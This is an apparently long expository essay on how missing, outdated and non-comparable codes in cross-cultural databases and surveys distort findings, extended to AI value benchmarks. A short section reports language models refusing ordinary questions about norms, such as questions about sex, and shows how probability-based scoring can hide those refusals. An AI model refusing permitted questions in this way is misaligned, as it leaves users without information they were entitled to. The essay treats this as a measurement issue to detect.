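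*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) then examined the data and code. The original analysis used 801 observations, of which Seshat had labelled 490 (61%) "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code turned all 490 into absences, which the original article did not mention. The remaining observations were 12 known absences and 299 known presences. The rate of moralizing gods is therefore 37% if blanks count as absences and 96% if the researcher drops them, and the true rate could be anything from 37% to 99%.

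The blanks were also concentrated in small societies. Of the 390 observations with a complexity score below 0.4, only 8 had any information about moralizing gods. Only one of the twelve regions, the Middle Yellow River valley, had a known absence before its first known presence. For the other eleven, the data could show when somebody first recorded such a god, but not that people had lacked one until then.

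Treating every blank as an absence amounts to setting *r₁* at 100%. In their supplement, Beheim and colleagues describe what has to happen before a belief reaches the database:

1. People come to believe in a power that punishes wrongdoing.
2. The wrongdoing falls under fairness, reciprocity or group loyalty. Murder and theft did not count, although the earliest Mesopotamian evidence they found concerns murder.
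3. Somebody writes the belief down in enough detail to code.
4. The text survives, and scholars learn to read it.
5. Seshat's researchers find the scholarship and enter it correctly.

Delays at any stage make a belief look younger than it is. In Hawai'i, for example, moralizing gods first appear in the data when Europeans who could write about them arrived, although evidence from elsewhere in Polynesia suggests that such beliefs were older. Delays affect the dating of social complexity less, because archaeologists can infer it from monuments and coins.

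### Whether the result really reversed

When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown observations, the estimated probability of moralizing gods at a complexity score near 0 was about the same as the original model's estimate at 0.6. The new model estimated that these gods emerged about 960 years before they were first recorded. The results were similar when they gave each unknown observation a 50% chance of being a presence. In a separate test, they kept the blanks as absences but moved the gods' first appearance in each region back by a century. Complexity then rose faster after the gods appeared than it had before.

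These results show that the original finding depended on the recoding, but they are weak evidence that the gods came first. With 299 presences and 12 absences, almost any model will estimate that moralizing gods were nearly everywhere. Sources may also record presence much more often than absence, in which case dropping the blanks overstates how common the gods were. Treating each blank as equally likely to be a presence or an absence avoids that problem, but it assumes that half of the undocumented small societies had such gods, which is close to assuming the answer. Bret Beheim told Retraction Watch (2021), a website that tracks withdrawn papers, that he objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about the missing data.

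Patrick Savage, one of the original authors, had already answered the one-century test in a blog post, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019). He argued that historians know how the gods arrived in six of the twelve regions. The Achaemenid Empire brought Zoroastrianism to what is now Pakistan, and Buddhism reached Japan from the mainland. Moving the date back puts each religion there a century before the people who brought it. In the other six regions, a shift of 100 years reversed none of the results, and reversing three of them took a shift of at least 500 years.

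This is a good answer to that test. But the date of a conquest only shows when the conquerors' religion arrived. The blanks leave open whether people in the region already had moralizing gods of their own. Conquest also distorts the complexity scores. Seshat gives the Deccan, in India, the population of the whole empire that annexes it, so its recorded population rises from 20,000 to 18 million and falls back to 20,000 a century later. When Beheim and colleagues excluded the six regions affected by conquest or mission, they found no significant difference between growth in the 700 years before the gods appeared and in the 700 years after.

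### The retraction and the corrected analysis

The original article was retracted in July 2021. In the notice, which Retraction Watch reprints, the authors accept that they should have labelled some entries "absent" or "inferred absent" in the data instead of converting unknowns to zeros during the analysis. They say that improved data still strongly support their conclusion, but that the changes are large enough to require a retraction.

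The corrected study, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022), uses an expanded database and tests cause and effect more directly. It upholds the original conclusion that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods, which did not contribute to those increases. A companion analysis, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), attributes the growth of both complexity and moralizing gods mainly to warfare, and secondarily to available resources.

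The new data give a written reason for each inferred absence. For Latium, the region around Rome, Seshat's *Moralizing Supernatural Concern and Punishment* infers from later Roman texts and neighbouring cultures that morality was not the main concern of religion between 3600 and 510 BCE. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) infer from similar oaths sworn by related peoples across Europe and Asia that morality was not the main concern in the Paris Basin before the Roman period, but that gods did punish individual wrongdoers. For the Mande people of the inland Niger delta, they found too little evidence to infer anything and left the entry as "unknown".

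They offer these examples in reply to critics who said that most of the blanks had simply become "inferred absences" without evidence. The reply is convincing on that point, since a reader can now look up a reason and dispute it. But many of the reasons rely on evidence from neighbouring or descendant societies. A single judgement about pre-Christian religion in Europe fills more than 30 centuries of the Paris Basin's record. Such entries make related societies look more alike than the direct evidence shows, which adds to Galton's problem. A statistical model should not treat them as separate observations.

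The answer also depends on how moralizing a religion has to be to count. Turchin and colleagues' experts could classify 27 religions that had grown up within a single society rather than being founded by a revelation. Nine had no supernatural punishment for wronging other people, 16 had a limited amount and two had a lot. So 18 of the 27 had moralizing punishment by the loosest standard, but only two did by the strictest. The corrected study concentrates on religions in which morality is a main concern, so its conclusion can be right even if weaker moralizing beliefs were common in small societies.

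### Seven morals in 60 societies

Harvey Whitehouse also co-wrote a study, published about a month before the *Nature* article, that treats blanks in the opposite way. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

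The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms in 60 societies from HRAF's texts. Coders marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, where one ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance, though seven other paragraphs on Chuuk supported respect for property.

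Sixty societies and seven morals make 420 cells, and the coders found evidence for 264 of them (63%). The number of societies with evidence ranged from 54 for property to 9 for fair division. Curry and colleagues don't treat the 156 blank cells as absences. They point out that the coders tended to find more of the morals in societies with more text in the archive (a correlation of 0.43), which suggests that many of the blanks reflect thin coverage there. The Somali, for example, very likely cared about more than the one moral for which the coders found evidence.

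The study gives strong evidence that when ethnographers discuss these behaviours in moral terms, they nearly always report approval. It doesn't show that all 60 societies hold all seven morals. The evidence is also much stronger for some morals than others, because it covers 54 societies for property but only nine for fair division. If 28% of the world's societies disapproved of fair division, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, a sample of 54 rules out disapproval rates much above 5%.

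The coding rules also favoured positive answers. Any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. There was no code for a society that was indifferent to a behaviour, although the authors report finding no such case. On fair division, a third coder who did not know the hypothesis agreed poorly with the other two (a kappa of 0.14), mainly because that coder also counted general praise for sharing. The low count for fairness therefore reflects a narrow definition as well as gaps in the sources.

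### Reading 256 societies by machine

To cover more societies, *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) replaced the coders with a dictionary. The dictionary lists words and phrases for each moral, such as "clan" for family and "equal share" for fairness, and a program counted them in 9,653 paragraphs that HRAF had indexed under ethics. The paper then used the hand-coded paragraphs to determine the minimum score that should count as evidence of the moral.

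| Moral | By hand, 60 societies | By machine, same 60 | By machine, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The program filled many of the blanks, but mostly with false positives. In the hand-coded paragraphs, coders found family values in 138. The program flagged 579, including only 110 of those 138. Kappa between the program and the hand codes ranged from 0.08 to 0.25. The bravery figures are not directly comparable because the dictionary also counted generosity. Alfano and colleagues recognise that the method overestimates how common the morals are. They argue that it probably does so equally in both groups of societies, so the true rates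 should be similar too. That is plausible because word frequencies barely differed between the groups, but nobody has hand-coded the additional societies to check.

A word count also can't test the theory's main prediction, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Of the 331 societies in the archive, 75 had no paragraphs indexed under ethics, so the table omits them. Including them as blanks would lower the share of societies with evidence for helping kin from 80% to 62%.

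The most informative finds came when Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs. In one, an ethnographer wrote that the !Kung "attach no value to fighting" and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. This is close to a known absence, which Curry's codebook had no way to record. Another passage describes Pashtun parents in Swat who encourage children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between morals, with courage outweighing property. That may be right for the theft example, but it doesn't fit the !Kung passage well.

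### Missing answers in AI datasets

AI datasets have the same four states, but the causes differ. The following account is inferred from how developers built the datasets, not from experiments on missing data.

The World Values Survey uses separate codes for different kinds of missing answers, with −1 for "don't know", −2 for no answer and −4 for a question that interviewers did not ask in that country. A developer has to remove these codes before calculating an average because they are not positions on the scale, but doing so also discards the information about why each answer is missing.

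Dropping "don't know" can make a country look more decided than it is. Suppose 40% of respondents say a practice is acceptable, 20% say it isn't and 40% don't know. Without the last group, the split becomes 67% to 33%. A model that gives those two probabilities scores 1, the maximum, on GlobalOpinionQA's similarity measure. If the developer keeps "don't know" as a third option and the model gives it no probability, the score falls to 0.51. Keeping it makes sense for questions of opinion, where having no view is a real position. For questions about norms, such as how to behave at a funeral, "don't know" may only mean that the respondent has never been to one.

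Questions that interviewers never asked cause a different problem, because they can distort comparisons between countries. Pew does not put every question to every country, so a country's average score on GlobalOpinionQA covers only the questions asked there. Suppose a model would score 0.8 on economic questions and 0.6 on religious ones in either of two countries. If one country is asked equal numbers of both and the other only economic questions, their averages are 0.7 and 0.8, although the model matches both countries equally well. Survey teams sometimes leave out questions that are too sensitive to ask in a country, and its people may differ most from the model on those questions. Comparing countries only on the questions they share removes the distortion but leaves fewer questions in the test.

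NormAd labels a story "neutral" when the stated norm does not cover the behaviour in it. The country may still have a norm about that behaviour that the Cultural Atlas doesn't mention, but users could easily take the label to mean that no such norm exists. If a model correctly calls the behaviour unacceptable based on an unlisted norm, it loses a point. A developer can check for this by asking people from the country about a sample of the neutral stories.

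Countries outside NormAd's 75 have no stories, and neither do groups within a country if nobody has described their manners online. As with Seshat's small societies, groups without writing are the most likely to be missing. If a developer fills the gaps with "no such norm" to complete a training set, the model's advice to visitors may be that anything is acceptable in the places with the least data. If the gaps stay empty, the model will probably infer answers from data on neighbouring groups and present them in the same confident tone, without the written reason that should accompany an inferred code.

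Pulotu's researchers coded a belief as absent from a Pacific religion only if the sources described that religion in detail and did not mention the belief. A developer could usefully apply the same rule and count an omission as evidence only if the source covers the topic thoroughly. A full guide to Indonesian weddings that doesn't mention removing shoes is some evidence that guests may keep them on, but a single paragraph on business meetings that doesn't mention it is not.

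### When a model refuses to answer

A refusal leaves a blank on the model's side of the comparison. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about norms, gets 54 right and refuses the other 40. Its accuracy is 90% if the developer drops the refusals and 54% if the developer counts them as errors. Both figures are valid. The first measures how far a user can trust the answers the model gives, and the second measures how often a user gets a correct answer.

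Refusals also cluster by topic. A model that refuses questions about sex, as two did in the test on ritual texts, could score well on a general test of norms while giving no information on a subject where cultures differ widely. Developers should therefore report refusals by topic and by country. If a model refuses a question about one country but answers it about another, the difference may be a bias.

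A test that uses answer probabilities, as GlobalOpinionQA does, can hide refusals. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 4%, "disagree" 1% and the opening words of a refusal 95%. If the researcher rescales the two answers to add up to 100%, the model appears to agree by 80% to 20%, although a user who asked the question would almost always get a refusal. Recording the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling would reveal this without extra runs of the model.

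## How coded practices go out of date

Even a complete table describes the past. An ethnographer observes a village for a year or two, a coder reads the account decades later, and other researchers may use the code for decades after that. By then the entry may be out of date for several reasons.

| What changed | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The practice | Parents stop arranging their children's marriages | Ask the same question again |
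| The coding | A new codebook counts a marriage as free if the couple could refuse it | Recode the old account under the new rules |
| The meaning of the words | "Marriage" comes to include same-sex couples | Ask people how they understood the question |

The value coded for a village can change for several reasons, only one of which is that the village's practice changed. A table doesn't distinguish between them, because each appears as a different number in the same column.

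### The ethnographic present

For much of the twentieth century, anthropologists wrote in the "ethnographic present", describing a people in the present tense whatever the date of the fieldwork. Edmund Leach complained that they produced studies of "Trobriand society" and not of Trobriand society in 1914, as if the islanders would stay the same "now and forever". According to an essay published by the journal American Ethnologist, which quotes this complaint, hardly any anthropologist would write that way today. This change does little to improve the databases, because they rely heavily on older books.

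In *Time and the Other* (1983), Johannes Fabian called the habit a "denial of coevalness", meaning that anthropologists wrote as though the people they studied were not living at the same time as themselves. Ssorin-Chaikov (2025), in *Time*, traces the idea to scholars who took living peoples as examples of early stages of human history. One of them wrote in 1800 that a traveller to the ends of the earth was travelling back in time. Colonial powers often justified their rule by calling other peoples backward, so writing in the present tense could leave out the colonial history that connected the ethnographer's society to the one in the book.

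*The Present Tense Again* (Sinclair 1993) defends the present tense, arguing that it brings writer, reader and the people described into one conversation, while the past tense is more likely to separate them. Sinclair adds that anthropologists use the present tense for different purposes, such as reporting what they saw, repeating what people told them and stating a theory. Margaret Mead wrote that a certain closeness between parent and child "is not found in Samoa". Sinclair classes this as a theory, but notes that a reader who saw it out of context could take it for an observation. Coders who work from single paragraphs risk the same mistake, because they read most sentences out of context.

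Fabian's remedy, portraying ethnographer and informants as sharing one time, also has problems. Birth, in *The creation of coevalness and the danger of homochronism*, lists four, including that peoples have different histories and different ideas of what time is. A database can reduce the damage without settling this argument if it attaches a date to every entry.

### Giving each entry a time focus

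An entry's time focus is the date it describes. *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* (Murdock and White, 1969) gives a mostly statistical reason for tying every society in the sample to a date as well as a community. Customs take time, often generations, to adjust to one another, so a researcher can treat two customs as connected only if the same people had both at once. If a marriage rule comes from an account of 1880 and a house type from one of 1950, the two may never have existed together. Murdock and White complained that the HRAF files collected everything on a society regardless of date, and that few researchers narrowed it down, although the files usually contained the dates they needed.

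Murdock and White left out ancient Egypt and Tasmania because they could not tie either to a particular place and date. They also let coders use observations from somewhat before or after a society's assigned date, provided the coders were cautious and gave their reasons, so an entry's date can be less exact than it looks.

According to *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'* (2025), 33% of the sample's data points describe the time before 1900, 56% describe 1900 to 1950, and only 9% describe later years.

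The larger Ethnographic Atlas has a few columns that record change directly. Gray counted 293 societies that once had slavery but no longer did, and 18 that did not originally farm with the plough but had adopted it by the time an ethnographer observed them. The column on girls' premarital behaviour has no code for a norm that has lapsed.

A time focus doesn't update an entry, but it lets a user estimate how far to trust it. If a practice has the same chance *p* of ending each year, the chance that it survives *t* years is

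(1 − *p*)^*t*.

With *p* at 1%, a custom that a coder dated to 1930 has a 0.99^96, or 38%, chance of surviving to 2026. The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Chance of ending each year | Described in 1930 | Described in 1950 | Described in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 83% | 86% | 98% |
| 1% | 38% | 47% | 92% |
| 3% | 5% | 10% | 78% |

If a society's row contains ten customs from 1930 and customs disappear at a rate of 1% a year, we would expect fewer than four to survive today, and the row would not show which ones.

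Real customs fade at different rates. Suppose half of them have a 0.2% chance of ending each year and half have a 3% chance. After 96 years, about 44% survive, and 94% of the survivors are from the group with the lower rate. A custom that has already lasted a century is therefore more likely to continue than its age suggests. The formula also leaves out revivals, and laws or wars that end many customs in the same year.

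### Codes that change between databases

A code can change while the society stays the same. The 1967 edition of the Atlas covered 862 societies. As Basava and colleagues (2023) note, others later revised and updated its codes, and Gray's 1998 version has about 400 more societies. The blog post *ethnographic atlas* (2007) reports that two societies, Chilcotin and Tokelau, appear twice in Gray's version. Two duplicates hardly affect a worldwide average, but the revisions are more troublesome because two studies can both use the Atlas and give the same society different codes. Someone comparing the two editions could also mistake a correction for a social change.

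The codebook that includes Murdock and Morrow's work shows how codes can change from one study to another. Their 1970 codes for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample had no entry on money for three societies and none on land transport for one. Murdock and Caterina Provost later used nearly the same categories in a scale of cultural complexity, in which every society has a code. At least one society also changed category, since the number with animal-drawn vehicles fell from 12 to 11. These changes may well be improvements, but the totals don't show which societies changed or why.

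Users of the same codebook have to work out for themselves how to correct a known error. Under water transport, code 1 means "none, but feasible" and covers 20 societies, while code 2 means "not feasible" and covers 56. A note beside them reads "1 & 2 should be reversed". The number of societies that had no water transport where it was feasible is 56 if the labels were swapped, but 20 if only the order of the scale is wrong.

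Copying also introduces errors. In one posted copy of Gray's codebook, the list of norms for girls' premarital behaviour ends with a seventh code, "Patrilineal (sons)", for 393 societies. That line belongs to a column on inheritance two places earlier. Adding up the counts reveals the mistake, because the genuine rows already equal the total number of societies. Two lines about farming and other food sources were similarly misplaced in the column on descent. A person would probably notice that "Patrilineal (sons)" is not a sexual norm, but a program that turns codebooks into training examples might reproduce the error.

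Categories also go out of use. Sinclair quotes a 1922 description that assigns the Andaman islanders to the "Negrito race", and remarks that such racial categories mattered at the time. A coder today would not use that category, even if nothing about the islanders had changed.

A team can separate a change in coding from a change in practice by having its current coders recode some of the old material. Suppose coders in 2010 marked 60% of a set of accounts as showing parental control over marriage, and coders in 2026 mark 45% of a comparable new set. When the 2026 coders recode the 2010 set, they find parental control in 50% of it. Of the apparent 15-point decline, ten points come from the coding and five from the accounts. AI developers who label items with a language model need the same check whenever they change model versions, because a new version, like a new coder, may apply the codes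 differently.

### The Atlas compared with living descendants

In *Tabulated nonsense?*, Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021) tested how much such old codes still reveal about people today. The title is Leach's phrase for cross-cultural comparisons based on such codes. They checked the Atlas against the Demographic and Health Surveys, large household surveys of women in developing countries. By matching respondents to Atlas societies by language, they obtained a sample of 791,086 people, interviewed between 1986 and 2016, who descend from 317 societies in 42 or 43 countries (the article gives both numbers).

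They went through the questionnaires for everything that had a counterpart in the Atlas or the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and found twelve measures. For eleven of them, they fitted the regression

*y* = α + β*x* + country + error,

where *y* is a woman's answer today and *x* is the old code for her ancestral society. The country term restricts the comparison to people in the same country. They had to omit it for the preference for sons, violence and the age gap between spouses, because the codes varied too little within countries.

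The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each old measure. For violence, it instead shows the difference between societies where wife-beating was common and those where it was not.

| Measure today | Change (confidence interval) | Average today | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with husband's family | +0.8 points (0.2 to 1.4) | 6.7% | 310 |
| Lives with wife's family | +0.2 points (0.05 to 0.4) | 4.8% | 310 |
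| Polygynous marriage | +2.1 points (0.4 to 3.9) | 29% | 272 |
| Owns animals | +4.2 points (2.1 to 6.3) | 58% | 240 |
| Owns farmland | +0.4 points (−3.6 to 4.4) | 62% | 236 |
| Sexual abstinence after a birth | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.20) | – | 85 |
| Length of breastfeeding | +0.003 SD (−0.09 to 0.09) | – | 40 |
| Considers virginity important | +0.8 points (0.01 to 1.6) | 93% | 24 |
| Preference for sons | +0.04 SD (0.01 to 0.07) | – | 19 |
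| Has experienced partner violence | +4.4 points (0.8 to 7.9) | 27% | 16 |
| Age gap between spouses | +0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | – | 14 |

The remaining measure is how far respondents live from their ancestors' homeland. Half of those whose location was known live within 168 kilometres of its centre, and about 12% live within 50 kilometres.

All eleven associations are positive, and nine are statistically distinguishable from zero, but many are small. The association for patrilocal residence (living with the husband's family) is 0.8 points, about 12% of today's low average. The result for virginity is fragile because nearly everyone now gives the same answer, and its interval includes zero once the analysis allows for dependence within countries as well as within societies.

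A good code can still have a small coefficient, because it describes a society while the answers come from individuals, who differ a great deal within any society. If differences between societies made up 4% of the variation among women, even a perfect and current code would give a coefficient of only 0.2 standard deviations.

The two measures without an association may be poor matches. The survey measures reliance on agriculture by whether a household owns farmland, but a landless labourer can depend entirely on farming. For breastfeeding, the old measure is the age when weaning began, and the new one is how long breastfeeding lasted. The codebook for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample records the beginning and end of weaning separately, and the most common age is 21 to 24 months for the beginning and 31 to 36 months for the end, so the two are not interchangeable. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues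 offer other guesses: male ethnographers may not have known much about weaning, or the practice may have changed.

### Accurate codes or lasting customs

A positive correlation between the codes and present practice requires some accuracy in the codes and some persistence in the customs, but you can't tell from its size how much of each there is. Suppose that, across societies, the codes correlate at 0.8 with what people did at the time, and past practice correlates at 0.3 with present practice. If the coding errors are unrelated to present practice, the codes will correlate with present practice at 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The result would be the same if the codes correlated at 0.3 with past practice and past practice correlated at 0.8 with present practice.

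Bahrami-Rad and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how informative the ethnographies were, reasoning that later social change can only have weakened the link between the ethnographies and descendants' behaviour. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but less secure if an ethnographer who knew little about one group filled the gaps with what was generally true of the region. The resulting code could predict the descendants' behaviour fairly well without being a good record of their ancestors. The country term reduces this risk in analyses that include it, but a country can contain several regions.

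A second account from the same period would help to separate accuracy from persistence. Suppose two ethnographers described the same societies without having read each other's work, which the calculation requires. Their codes correlate at 0.64, and each set correlates at 0.24 with the present. The persistence is then the square root of 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.64, which is 0.3, and each ethnographer's accuracy is 0.24 / 0.3, or 0.8.

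The test also compares societies with each other, so it doesn't show whether the level recorded for any one of them is accurate. If every ethnographer had exaggerated patrilocal residence by the same amount, the coefficients would be unchanged. The study is therefore good evidence that the Atlas as a whole contains some real information, and it supports using many codes together in comparisons. It gives much less support to a developer who uses a single code to tell users that married couples in a particular society live with the husband's family.

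### How fast survey answers move

Surveys repeat the same questions, so they can show change that a single ethnography cannot. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries over seven waves of the World Values Survey, from 1981 to 2022. They put 40 values on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers in each country, and measured how much the national averages varied in each wave.

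The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 values. It increased by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% for euthanasia and by 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The growth was clearest over the first five waves of the survey and then levelled off. New countries joining the survey could explain some of the growth, but national values also diverged after the 1990s in a fixed set of 33 countries. The spread in that set did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

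| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality justifiable, 0 to 1 (2000 to 2020) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Obedience important in a child (first to latest survey) | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Responsibility important in a child (2000 to about 2020) | Canada | 53% | 47% |
| | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |

Attitudes toward homosexuality in Hong Kong and Canada moved in the same direction, but the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. On obedience, a dataset built from the first survey would show Australians valuing it more than Pakistanis do, but Pakistanis now value it much more.

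Canada's average rose by about 0.0125 a year. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.35, a random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.015. At that rate, the average moves by more than the survey's margin of error in about 15 months. Few values change that quickly, and a slower one may stay within the margin for a decade.

Part of a change like this may come from a shift in what the question's words mean to people. A Canadian asked about homosexuality could have had a legally married couple in mind after 2005, but not in 2000. Labels can also misdescribe what a survey asked. Jackson and Medvedev introduce the Hong Kong figures as belief in children's "work ethic" and then report the share who chose "responsibility", which many parents would consider a different quality. A developer who copies survey data should keep the full wording of each question.

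### What ageing does to AI datasets

The World Values Survey dates its eighth wave to 2024–2026. GlobalOpinionQA appeared in 2023, so it can't include answers from that wave, and its scores measure closeness to earlier opinion. The Indonesian interviews from 2018 are eight years old.

A test based on old survey data can give a model a lower score for matching current opinion. Suppose a country was evenly split on a question when the survey took place and is now split 75% to 25%. On GlobalOpinionQA's similarity measure, a model that matches current opinion exactly scores 0.78, while one that reproduces the old split scores 1, so a developer who picks the higher score will pick the outdated model.

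The new wave allows a better test. For each question on which the average answer has changed, a developer can calculate how far the model's average is from the old one towards the new one. If the old average is 0.49, the new one is 0.74 and the model's is 0.55, the model is 0.06 along a gap of 0.25, or about a quarter of the way. Questions on which countries moved in opposite directions are especially useful. A model that lags behind would overstate support for obedience in Australia and understate it in Pakistan, whereas one that leans towards liberal answers would understate it in both.

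Language models may also help keep old descriptions in circulation, though this is an inference from how they learn rather than an experimental result. Their training text includes plenty of recent writing about a large country, but for a small society it may consist mostly of a few ethnographies and the many summaries based on them. If those are written in the present tense, little in the text itself shows that they describe the 1930s. A user may then get the answer that the people "live by hunting" or "insist on virginity", which repeats the fault that Fabian criticised. When people publish such answers online, later models may learn from them, and the old account will seem to have new support.

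Training on coded data could strengthen the effect, because a table leaves out the clues to a date that a book contains, such as a mention of a colonial officer. The risk is smaller for a model that searches the web before answering, if newer sources exist. Old material is still worth including, because the associations that Bahrami-Rad and colleagues found suggest that it carries some information, and for some groups there may be nothing else. A developer can keep the date in the sentence, since "In the 1930s, an ethnographer reported that…" is a safer training example than "They believe that…".

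Each entry in a value dataset should have separate fields for when people were observed or interviewed, when someone assigned the code, and which version of the codebook or question applied. Developers can use the first date to decide what to check again. Repeating every question each year would be expensive, but they could repeat a small fixed set that covers topics on which attitudes change quickly, such as homosexuality and divorce, and a random selection of the rest. The random selection matters because a value that was stable for thirty years can start to change. When answers change, the dataset should keep the old ones beside the new ones, because a developer who overwrites them can no longer tell a change in society from a mistake in the first survey.

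## Whether a score or training target means the same across cultures and for a model

A recent, dated answer can still mislead if the question meant something different to the person who gave it. Anthropologists distinguish emic descriptions of a custom, which use the people's own categories, from etic descriptions, which use common categories that an analyst applies to every culture.

The linguist Kenneth Pike derived the terms "emic" and "etic" from "phonemic" and "phonetic", as Lancaster University's *Emic-etic distinction* explains. Phoneticians use different symbols for the p in "pin" and the p in "spin", because a puff of air follows only the first. English speakers treat the two as the same sound, but Hindi speakers don't. According to *Émique* (2017), the anthropologist Marvin Harris later "hardened" the distinction into an opposition between what local people say and what outsiders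 observe.

Codebooks and international surveys need shared (etic) categories, because societies described only in their own terms can't be compared. But a shared category can fit a local norm badly. In a 2016 experiment, Clark Barrett and colleagues told people in ten societies short stories about theft and other wrongs, and asked how bad each act was. People in the Yasawa Islands of Fiji chose the middle of the scale for nearly every act, whether or not the person in the story had meant to do it.

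The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. He cited ethnography showing that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from people they know, and that they routinely share goods according to need. The theft in the story was between strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know one another. A single code for whether Yasawans disapprove of theft or tolerate it would therefore be wrong about either the resorts or the neighbours.

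Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or all of the variation. His team had knowingly given up detail on each society to collect comparable data on many. Sperber would have first asked fieldworkers how each society judges accidental harm, before anyone designed a common test. A norm dataset can keep some local detail and some comparability by recording the local term and who the rule protects alongside the common category.

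### Three levels of measurement invariance

Survey researchers can test part of the problem statistically. A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Researchers usually assume that several questions reflect one underlying value, which nobody can observe directly. For each question,

answer = τ + λ × value + error.

The loading, λ (lambda), is how many points the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* sets out three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last.

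| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the value | Whether the same broad idea exists |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Spread, and relationships with other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | National averages |

Suppose a question about divorce has a loading of 1.5 in two countries, but an intercept of 2 in the first and 4 in the second, where people avoid the low end of the scale. If the average underlying value is 2 in both, the average answers are 5 and 7, so the countries seem to differ by two points even though their values are the same. A researcher could still compare how strongly the value is related to age in each country, because a one-unit change in the value moves the answer by 1.5 points in both.

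People also judge themselves against those around them. Pollet and colleagues give the example of asking people to rate their height from 1 to 7. Indians and the Dutch might give the same average rating, although the Dutch are much taller.

### The dispute over World Values Survey scales

Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested a widely used scale that combines 12 World Values Survey questions on personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality and people's say in public decisions. In each of ten cultural zones, at least one question had a very weak, insignificant or negative loading, so the scale failed even the configural test. But the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality were comparable across all the countries when tested with a method that tolerates small differences.

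In an earlier test, Alemán and Woods found that the survey's value scales were mostly comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. Their test covered four of the ten zones, with only one country in three of them, but Sokolov's wider test led to the same conclusion.

Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who developed these scales, reply that the critics apply the wrong standard. They consider the index formative, meaning that its parts define the value and needn't correlate among individuals, much as a radio and a bicycle can both count towards a household's wealth. They also say that they measure societies, that the parts do correlate at that level, and that the index predicts outcomes such as democracy. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, objects that this lets a researcher declare that a concept exists everywhere without testing it. People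 in a country where answers to the questions don't correlate can then appear as if they had failed an exam.

*Non-invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes* (2021), by Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues, adds that if nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest answer to two questions, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly, even if everyone understands the questions perfectly. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that methods for graded answers can deal with this. They also point out that defending the index by its correlations with other variables assumes that the index is comparable, which is the point in dispute.

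That last objection is hard to answer. But a scale that fails a strict test can still be useful, and the result for the three questions on sexual choice suggests that some comparisons are sound. An AI developer can reduce the risk by comparing countries on single questions that have passed such tests instead of on broad indices.

Surveys find strong support for democracy in many autocracies, but *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites evidence that people there often understand it as a mixture of free elections and things such as military or religious rule. A scale of these authoritarian notions failed the configural test across 60 countries. If training data records only that most people in such a country support democracy, a model can't learn from it what they mean by the word.

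### When a model answers the questionnaire

Testing a model adds a comparison between people and something that has no job, family or neighbours. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which three models took a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, and their answers didn't fall into the five groups found in people. The usual measure of internal consistency still looked good, so a researcher who checked only that would have missed the failure.

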